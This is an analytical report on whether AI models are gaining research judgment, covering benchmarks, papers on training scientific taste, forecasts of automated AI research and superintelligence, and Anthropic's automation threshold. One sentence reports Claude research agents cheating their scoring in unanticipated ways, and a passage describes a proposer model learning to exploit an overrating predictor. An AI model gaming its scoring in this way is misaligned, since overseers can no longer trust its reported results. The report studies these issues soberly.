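Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. As the company makes clear, the 64% therefore does not mean that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. Similarly, a chess program that beat a grandmaster's move in 64% of positions would be less impressive if someone had selected only positions where the grandmaster made a mistake.

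Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the time at detours and 20% of the time when the researcher chose well would win half the time overall only if detours made up more than two thirds of all decisions. Real sessions also include many ordinary choices that belong in neither group, so we can't tell from these two figures whether the models or the researchers choose better overall.

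The 20% figure also suggests that the Claude judge doesn't always prefer Claude's suggestions, because the models would then have won far more often against strong human moves. But the judge may still have favoured the models at the detours. It could see the delay the researcher's choice had caused, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have looked plausible and still led to a detour of its own. Anthropic could check this by continuing some sessions from the same point with each suggestion and comparing how long they take.

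The comparison between models is more reliable, because every model was tested on the same moments and graded by the same kind of judge. The result suggests that newer models are better at avoiding a wrong turn that a researcher took. This is a useful part of judgment that agents in the shadow evaluation badly needed. However, in each session the researcher had already chosen the problem and done the work leading up to the decision.

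### When agents can measure their own progress

The same article reports a much more dramatic result from a project in which Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another.

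Anthropic scored the results on the same kind of scale as RE-Bench, with the weak model's performance at 0% and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers at 100%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the two in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. If each researcher worked 40 hours that week, the agents had about ten times as many hours. We don't know what the researchers could have done with ten weeks, but the agents' result would be valuable even if people could eventually have matched it, since agents can work in parallel and people are expensive. A bigger problem is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have found something that works mainly on the small models they were studying.

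Anthropic describes this as an open-ended project in which people did little more than set the direction. Kirgis and colleagues class it with tasks that a computer can score. Both descriptions are fair, but the second better explains why the agents did so well. The agents designed every experiment, which takes judgment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could check after each experiment how much of the gap they had closed. In the shadow evaluation, the agents had no score to show them that they had given up on a good idea.

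### Designing a test that METR would use

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out METR's latest results on public models. METR is best known for its time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long humans take to do the tasks it completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the November update also included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

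Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgment because the result is hard to check quickly. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find a task that depends on it, and foresee how a model might score well without it.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is an acceptable attempt rather than an evaluation METR would adopt. METR's own wording is the better guide because it also shows how much the models have improved over the past year.

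The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two months earlier, METR had also included a test of conceptual arguments in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). A model may lose marks in such a test, as in Anthropic's TASTE, for disagreeing with the raters as well as for reasoning badly.

Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Experts have to spend time on each answer, and they may change their standards as the answers improve. The lack of established trends on these tasks matters because much of the evidence on the pace of AI research, including METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies on progress at clearly defined tasks.

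### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents. The September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. OpenAI measured output in tokens, so this result may understate how much the agents contribute to planning. An agent can write thousands of tokens of code to run one experiment, but it needs only a sentence to recommend abandoning a project. Owen's interviews suggested that human researchers also spend little time on planning.

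The report's account of who makes decisions gives clearer evidence. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and steer agents during the work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers tasks that agents finished without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

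Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. If agents always completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large change in the mix of tasks seems unlikely in seven months, and the agents did get better models in that time. But OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, and the published figures don't separate the effect of that change from the effect of better agents.

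The success rates also don't show a consistent pattern of good coding and bad judgment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. An agent may therefore fail at real research work because the code is difficult, even if its judgment is good.

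Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time with data from inside AI companies. The benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Poor judgment may account for part of this gap, but the gap is hard to interpret because real tasks also involve large, messy codebases and unwritten instructions, difficulties that benchmark designers usually remove.

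OpenAI's interviews bear more directly on judgment. The Rundown AI reports that researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

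These are recollections, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged over a week of conversation with an agent. People may also remember their own contributions better, or credit an agent with an insight that they had to pick out from 50 useless suggestions. OpenAI could get better evidence by recording who proposed each experiment, and how promising it seemed, before anyone ran it. A year of such records would show whether the agents' proposals succeed as often as the researchers', at least among the proposals that somebody thought worth trying.

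## Does judgment improve along with coding skill, and can it be trained?

Coding skill should pull further ahead of research judgment with each new generation of models if developers can train judgment only by asking experts or waiting years for results, but the gap may close if they can train it on experiments.

### Why coding might run ahead, and why it might not

The blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states the first possibility as a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It gives five conditions. People must agree on what counts as a good solution. Checks must take seconds, work on many solutions at once and track solution quality closely. They should also show how good each solution is, not only whether it passes.

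Code with a good set of tests meets or nearly meets these conditions, while a research direction meets almost none. The post's example of the opposite extreme from code is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

Even when a computer can score a research idea, the score may be expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimated the cost of rewarding a model with the results of its own experiments. Testing one proposal meant training a language model with 486 million parameters, which takes about 45 GPU-hours. They assumed 100 rounds of training, with 32 research situations per round and eight proposals for each situation:

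100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 experiments

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

That would cost over $16 million. Running the tests for 25,600 short programs costs almost nothing by comparison. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes this difference in the cost of checking as the standard explanation of why models are good engineers but struggle with novel research. Some researchers also use it to argue that an AI research intern is further away than one would expect from coding scores.

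The counter-argument is that expensive training is still possible. A program can turn an experiment's result into a reward, so if developers can afford enough experiments, or find a cheaper substitute, they can train a model to choose experiments much as they train it to code. The Claude agents that recovered 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong model show how useful such results can be. Anthropic concluded from that project that automated research is "already practical" where the outcome can be graded. But the agents also cheated the scoring in ways Anthropic hadn't anticipated, so a result that is easy to check can still be misleading.

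This counter-argument works well for designing experiments and predicting their results, but badly for choosing problems, because you can't tell from a training run whether the question was worth asking. Both arguments could therefore be right about different parts of judgment.

### Does judgment rise with general capability?

TasteVal's compute multiplier has recently doubled about every three months. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index (interval 3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before that. Under the new trend, a model ten points ahead of another has a multiplier about 4.5 times as large, up from about 1.6 times under the old one.

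The correlation between judgment and general capability doesn't show that they are the same thing, because almost any two abilities that have improved since 2023 will rise together. A line fitted to release dates explains 96% of the variation in the multiplier, about the same as the 95% explained by a line fitted to the index.

The change in the trend also fits poorly with the idea of a single ability, because each point on the index now goes with more than three times as much improvement in the multiplier (measured in doublings) as before. Part of that change may come from how the multiplier behaves near the experts' level, as discussed earlier. The index also isn't a measure of coding. To find out whether improving coding skill also improves judgment, researchers could train a model on coding alone and test it on TasteVal before and after.

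Jaffe and Sherburn think experimental taste may so far have improved as a by-product of general progress, because companies may not yet be training for it directly. But the parts of judgment have improved at different speeds. On the same benchmark, models have become much more efficient at choosing experiments, while their predictions of the results have improved slowly.

Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than the best experts on TasteVal. But on TASTE, which uses researchers' preferences as its ground truth, it and GPT-5.6 Sol, another strong coding model, did about as well as guessing. This contrast fits the argument that models mainly acquire the judgment that experiments can verify, but it is weak evidence because TASTE is small and its scores depend on the instructions.

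### Training on journals' decisions

If experiments are too slow or expensive, developers could use records of choices that scientists have already made. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' choices of what to publish. They reduced recent articles in eight fields to short pitches that kept the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. A model had to place each pitch in one of four tiers, based on the standing of the journal that had published the article, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

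Gong and colleagues studied management most closely, using 120 pitches. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1% in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 27.1% in May. They then fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their tiers.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models, average | 31.1% |
| 48 editors and editorial board members, individually | 36.2% |
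| Majority vote of those editors, on the 89 pitches without a tie | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The best of the four was Qwen3-4B, a small model that took about one GPU-hour to fine-tune. In the other fields, the best fine-tuned model's scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

These are large gains, but the 31.1% figure understates how well the leading models could already judge pitches. Gong and colleagues also showed some models two management pitches at a time and asked which ranked higher, a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards, and GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time without any fine-tuning. The models could already tell better pitches from worse ones fairly well, but they put the boundaries between journal tiers in the wrong places. Six of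 the eleven models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. Much of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning how strictly to grade.

It is unclear whether the models learned to recognise good ideas or the habits of editors. Gong and colleagues argue that surface clues can't explain the results, because the same models scored close to chance before fine-tuning. That doesn't follow, because a model may need thousands of examples to learn which phrases and topics leading journals favour. Articles in those journals have also usually been through demanding revision, which could leave traces in how the authors frame the question.

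A test with much shorter pitches is more informative. When Gong and colleagues removed much of the theoretical framing and the language about the article's contribution, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The score of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The two models scored similarly on the full pitches, but the smaller one evidently depended much more on how the idea was presented.

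Even GPT-4.1 learned to predict an institution's choices, which can be wrong. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit editors' documented preference for incremental over novel work.

### Training on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge on citations instead. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper in each pair had received significantly more citations than the other. The model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks one paper. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking the paper with more citations.

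Training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting a pair as correct only if the model got it right in both orders. GPT-5.4, a strong general model, scored about the same (81.6%) without this training. Some of these papers' reputations may be in the models' training data, but Qwen3-30B also improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025.

Written reasoning did no harm in Tong and colleagues' study. In Gong and colleagues' study, however, reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached only 40.3% on the management pitches, well below direct fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues' predictor of experimental results also did worse when it reasoned first. Tong and colleagues' success makes it unlikely that judgment is generally too intuitive to put into words, though they had far more training data.

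The researchers also tested whether the model had just learned to prefer famous researchers or fashionable topics. They compared papers linked to the same professor, then papers on closely matched topics. The two Qwen3 models still improved by 8 to 12 percentage points in both comparisons. Qwen3-30B also became better at picking the paper with the higher peer-review score, going from 76.8% to 88.5%, although its training used only citations. Scientific Judge had therefore learned something that reviewers and citing authors both value. That may include the quality of the idea, but it may also include a clear abstract and a topic that many people can build on.

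Tong and colleagues then used a version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. The model reads a paper's title and abstract and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is its share of wins:

reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

If the model writes eight ideas, for example, one that beats six of the other seven earns a reward of 6/7, or about 0.86.

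Three other language models then compared ideas from before and after training on 200 papers, and by majority vote they preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues used a judge that had never been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. An unchanged model would win about 50%, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came without citations. The model may have learned mostly to produce ideas that language models prefer. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si's earlier follow-up study showed that ratings of AI proposals can fall far when somebody does.

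### Training on experiments

Rewards based on experiments avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. Si, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026) built a system that automatically turns ideas into code and runs them. They used it on two tasks, pretraining a small language model more effectively in a fixed time and improving the method that trains another model to solve mathematics problems. They then used the results as rewards to train Qwen3-30B. On the first task, each round of this training tested 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs.

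The average idea improved, but the best idea in each round did not. In mathematics, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. That was still below the 48.0% scored by the method the model was trying to improve.

On the pretraining problem, 51 of the model's 128 ideas at the start were versions of two simple changes: swapping one standard normalisation step for another, or averaging saved copies of the model. After 68 rounds, 119 were. Both changes were easy to program and reliably earned some reward. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training. The reward, which was meant to improve the model's ideas, also taught it to avoid coding failures. Better coding skill would reduce this problem but wouldn't by itself make the model explore more widely.

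Lin and colleagues replaced most of the experiments with predictions. GPT-6 Sol read the records of 100 real experiments and predicted how much each new proposal would help. The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proposals with high predicted gains and for variety. At three points during training, they ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to GPT-6 Sol's records. The whole process used 200 real runs instead of 25,600.

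The final test involved actually running the models' proposals on ten new tasks. The table gives the reduction in prediction error for ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and for diffusion models, which can fill in many tokens at once. The two columns use different units.

| Model making the proposals | Average gain, ordinary models | Proposals that made ordinary models worse | Average gain, diffusion models |
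|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 experiment records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

This is good evidence that developers can train at least one part of judgment, proposing useful changes to a given system. A fixed coding agent, GPT-6 Astra, implemented the proposals, so better coding can't explain the improvement. However, the trained model's lead over GPT-6 Sol is less consistent than the averages suggest. On ordinary models, it beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 51.7% of the research situations, so much of its lead comes from large wins in some of them. A laboratory might still prefer the trained model, since one large improvement can be worth more than several small ones.

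Real runs during training were essential for keeping the predictions reliable. Lin and colleagues also trained a version without them. Its predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at first, but only 37% of the time by the end of a longer training run, which is worse than chance. The proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposals that the predictor overrated. One was a change to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, in a small language model called NanoChat. The predictor forecast that the change would help, but it did harm. Without real runs, the change's share of the proposals for NanoChat rose from 30% to 79%. In the main version, a real run exposed the mistake and the share fell to 8%.

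### Do the gains carry over?

A company would want judgment that still works on a new kind of problem. Lin and colleagues ran a limited test of this by leaving one model family, Qwen3, out of training. On that family, the trained model's proposals produced an average gain of 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records. The task was still to improve the training of a small language model, so the result doesn't show that the model would choose well in other areas, such as interpretability research.

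Carry-over between scientific fields was weaker. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers, its accuracy in physics rose by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 when the training covered all fields. In Gong and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 trained on management averaged 37.9% in the seven other fields, while much smaller models trained on each field averaged 58% to 65%. Qwen3-4B, the best model in management, scored only 32.4% elsewhere, about as well as leading models without such training.

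Poor transfer between fields is possible evidence, but not proof, that the models learned each field's conventions. A human economist with excellent judgment may also judge psychology papers badly, because judgment depends on knowing what people have tried before. *Research is exploration* takes this view, treating taste as accumulated experience that generalises only to a limited extent and becomes less useful as research advances.

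*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) supports the idea that experience matters, using more than 2,600 records of AI experiments from nine research settings. Giving models records from the same setting improved their ranking of new experiments, sometimes by more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. In projects with a fixed number of experiments, records from the same setting raised the best improvement found by 15.8%. Records from other settings raised it by 11.6%, so much of the benefit carried over, at least within AI research.

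Experience goes out of date, though. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, and it put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. They attribute this to rising standards at the leading journals. AI research changes much faster than management research, so a model trained on last year's experiments may need retraining on new ones fairly soon.

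## How much would better judgment speed up AI research?

Better judgment produces more progress per experiment, but how much this speeds up research depends on what else is slowing it down. Suppose a project takes 20 days, ten to write code and ten to run experiments on a fixed set of GPUs. An agent that codes instantly would leave only the ten days of experiments. If better judgment then halved the number of experiments needed to reach the same result, the project would take five days.

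AI companies are moving towards this situation. Anthropic reports that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

### Judgment in the AI Futures Model

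The AI Futures Project built this idea into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The tool simulates a leading AI company that develops an "automated coder" able to replace the company's entire coding staff, then an AI researcher with taste as good as the best human's, and finally superintelligence. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

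Judgment matters most after the automated coder arrives. The simulation calculates progress from this product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on both coding labour and computing power, and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Once coding is plentiful, more of it adds little, but better research taste still multiplies the value of every experiment. The forecasters rate the median human researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7. They acknowledge that many of their settings are intuitive guesses.

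Better taste produces better AI, which in turn has better taste, but ideas become harder to find. For example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one require 1.5 times as much research effort. The next doubling then takes 25% less time if AI's taste doubles in the meantime, but 25% more if taste improves by only 20%.

The forecasters call the accelerating case a "taste-only singularity". In this case, once AI research is fully automated, each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the last because of better taste alone, without more coding or computing power. This happened in 38% of the December 2025 simulations that used the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

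The result depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. Nobody had measured this directly, so the forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other skills.

### Substituting TasteVal's measurement

TasteVal measures research judgment directly, by how much computing time a model's choice of experiments saves. Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate into the AI Futures Model and ran 10,000 simulations. They used the other settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, had chosen in August 2026.

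| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index points needed to double taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median date moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it requires several assumptions.

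They assume that the rate since GPT-5.2 will continue, although it is based on less than a year of releases. They also assume that the parts of judgment TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. This assumption is the hardest to accept, because models' predictions of experimental results have improved slowly even on TasteVal's own tasks, and OpenAI's models wrote much better study designs than GPT-4 but did not ask better questions than a leading scholar.

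The rate, measured on one-GPU tasks with a clear score, must also hold for a company's largest experiments. The four tasks with a hidden metric offer a little evidence that it does, though they are small too. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold on these tasks, compared with eightfold on the normal versions, so hiding the metric didn't slow the improvement.

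Even if every assumption holds, the measurement is imprecise. TasteVal is a reason to expect taste to improve faster than Kokotajlo assumed, but it doesn't rule out his original figure of about 8, which falls within the interval for TasteVal's rate (3.1 to 8.8 points). The shift from 51% to 88% shows how sensitive the forecast is to this one rate.

### When would progress accelerate on its own?

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question as economists. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

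return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a company can train an equally capable model with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

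The last quantity is about 6.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1% increase in training compute has been associated with a rise of about 0.065 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% improvement in algorithms has the same effect. Progress therefore accelerates on its own if one index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15.4%.

A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 index points. At the threshold, each index point raises research effort by about 15.4%, so 0.065 points raise it by 1%, which is just enough to produce another 1% improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

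Cunningham and colleagues think the real effect has been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when coding tools had no clear overall benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gives:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

At this rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, which leads to an even smaller one. AI would still make research faster, but the growth rate would fall over time unless the company kept adding people or chips. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, because staff estimated it themselves. But 0.09 is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new point is probably rising.

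The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list a study that found algorithms improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. If we change only that figure, the threshold falls to about 0.07, so 0.09 is enough for progress to accelerate on its own.

### What judgment adds to the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work. In their calculation, more capable AI helps because each AI researcher gets more done. Jaffe and Sherburn add a separate benefit, which is that better taste gets more progress out of each hour of experiments. If the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 index points, each point adds:

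ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151

One more index point is therefore worth about as much as 15% more computing power for experiments. This is almost exactly the threshold, but the benefit applies only to the share of the research budget that goes on experiments directed by AI. The full condition is:

γ × share spent on AI researchers + 0.151 × share spent on AI-directed experiments > 0.154

Here γ measures the value of better AI researchers compared with more of them. If γ is 0.2, one more index point is worth about as much as 20% more copies of the AI. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, and the table uses 0.2.

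| How the company spends its research budget | Without better taste | With better taste |
|---|---|---|
| Half on AI researchers, half on experiments | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| A third each on AI researchers, experiments and human researchers | 0.07 | 0.12 |

In the fully automated company, better taste raises the total from well below the threshold to above it. In the company that still pays people, the total stays below the threshold, reaching only 0.150 even with γ at 0.3, the top of the range.

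Full automation matters this much because a rise in the index doesn't improve the third of the budget that pays people, so the rest has to improve much faster to compensate. Jaffe and Sherburn find that when a third of spending goes to people, progress accelerates on its own only if γ is in the upper half of its range, and never if experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Companies are probably nearer to this case than to full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model, and people still set the research priorities at OpenAI.

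The 0.151 and the earlier 0.09 describe different conditions, so adding them doesn't show that progress is already accelerating on its own. The 0.09 describes companies in which people have directed the work, while the 0.151 applies in full only if AI directs every experiment and experiments take the whole budget. The two may also overlap, since an AI researcher may get more done partly because it chooses better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that γ doesn't already include this benefit.

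The interval for TasteVal's rate implies a benefit of 0.08 to 0.22 per index point. With half the budget spent on experiments, a fully automated company would need a γ of about 0.23 at the low end of that range, but less than 0.09 at the high end.

### Can research accelerate without better judgment?

Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than these calculations suggest. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work. Anthropic concludes that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting directions, which is less than a tenth of the work, and each could direct far more projects.

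METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) independently supports this view. Its model has eight settings instead of the AI Futures Model's 33 and doesn't rely on superhuman research taste, but its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is still late 2032. Superhuman taste might therefore make powerful AI arrive some years sooner without being necessary for it.

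Anthropic's argument is convincing about rare, brilliant ideas. The TasteVal results support it, since the best models outperformed experts without inventing anything. But incremental research also takes judgment about what to scale up, which failure to investigate and when to stop. Anthropic says progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. A researcher who needs half as many experiments gains as much as one who can run them twice as fast.

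Incremental improvements can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level GPU code, where perfect code would only double the speed if the existing code already uses half of what the chip can do. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt" that ends when the remaining obstacles lie elsewhere. A company would then need a person or AI system to recognise that the old line of work was finished and choose a better one.

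Part of Anthropic's evidence for a large speed-up is that its engineers' code output rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this need not mean a similar increase in research progress, though some of his colleagues disagree. When coding takes less effort, people test more ideas, but the share that turn out to be good may stay about the same. Better judgment would raise that share.

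### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside evidence so far. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

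The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

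METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI assistance alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

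METR's result partly supports Anthropic's argument. Progress roughly doubled in speed while, by Anthropic's account in June, people were still better than AI at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. A large speed-up evidently doesn't require AI to take over those decisions. But the doubling doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating on its own, since Anthropic kept adding chips and people throughout.

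Comparing Anthropic's staff survey with METR's estimate also suggests that something other than people's time limits progress. In March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, yet METR estimates that the company as a whole is improving only about twice as fast as before. The figures use different starting points, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, one would expect such a gap if faster researchers were waiting for the same GPUs.

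Better judgment may already have contributed to the doubling. METR's faster trend begins in October 2025 and TasteVal's in December, so models became much better at choosing experiments during the same period. The 80% figure covers every kind of AI assistance, so it doesn't show how much came from better choices rather than faster coding. Anthropic could find out by using TasteVal's method to compare an old model with a new one on its own research problems.

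## Could a judgment measure serve as a second warning threshold?

Anthropic already has a warning threshold for AI research automation, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met that threshold. The announcement was about the pace of progress. Neither Anthropic nor its main competitors have a separate threshold for research judgment.

### What companies and laws already require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is replacement, where AI models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", where Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. For acceleration to count, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains much of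 the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

The normal rate is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help, whichever is higher. Suppose a company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms both triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so double the rate means an 81-fold improvement in one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would be a much lower threshold, since Anthropic's median survey respondent already reported a fourfold gain.

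Anthropic made the announcement on 10 November in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

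Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It recommends stricter protections for the whole industry, including controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't bypass, but says it can't commit to them on its own.

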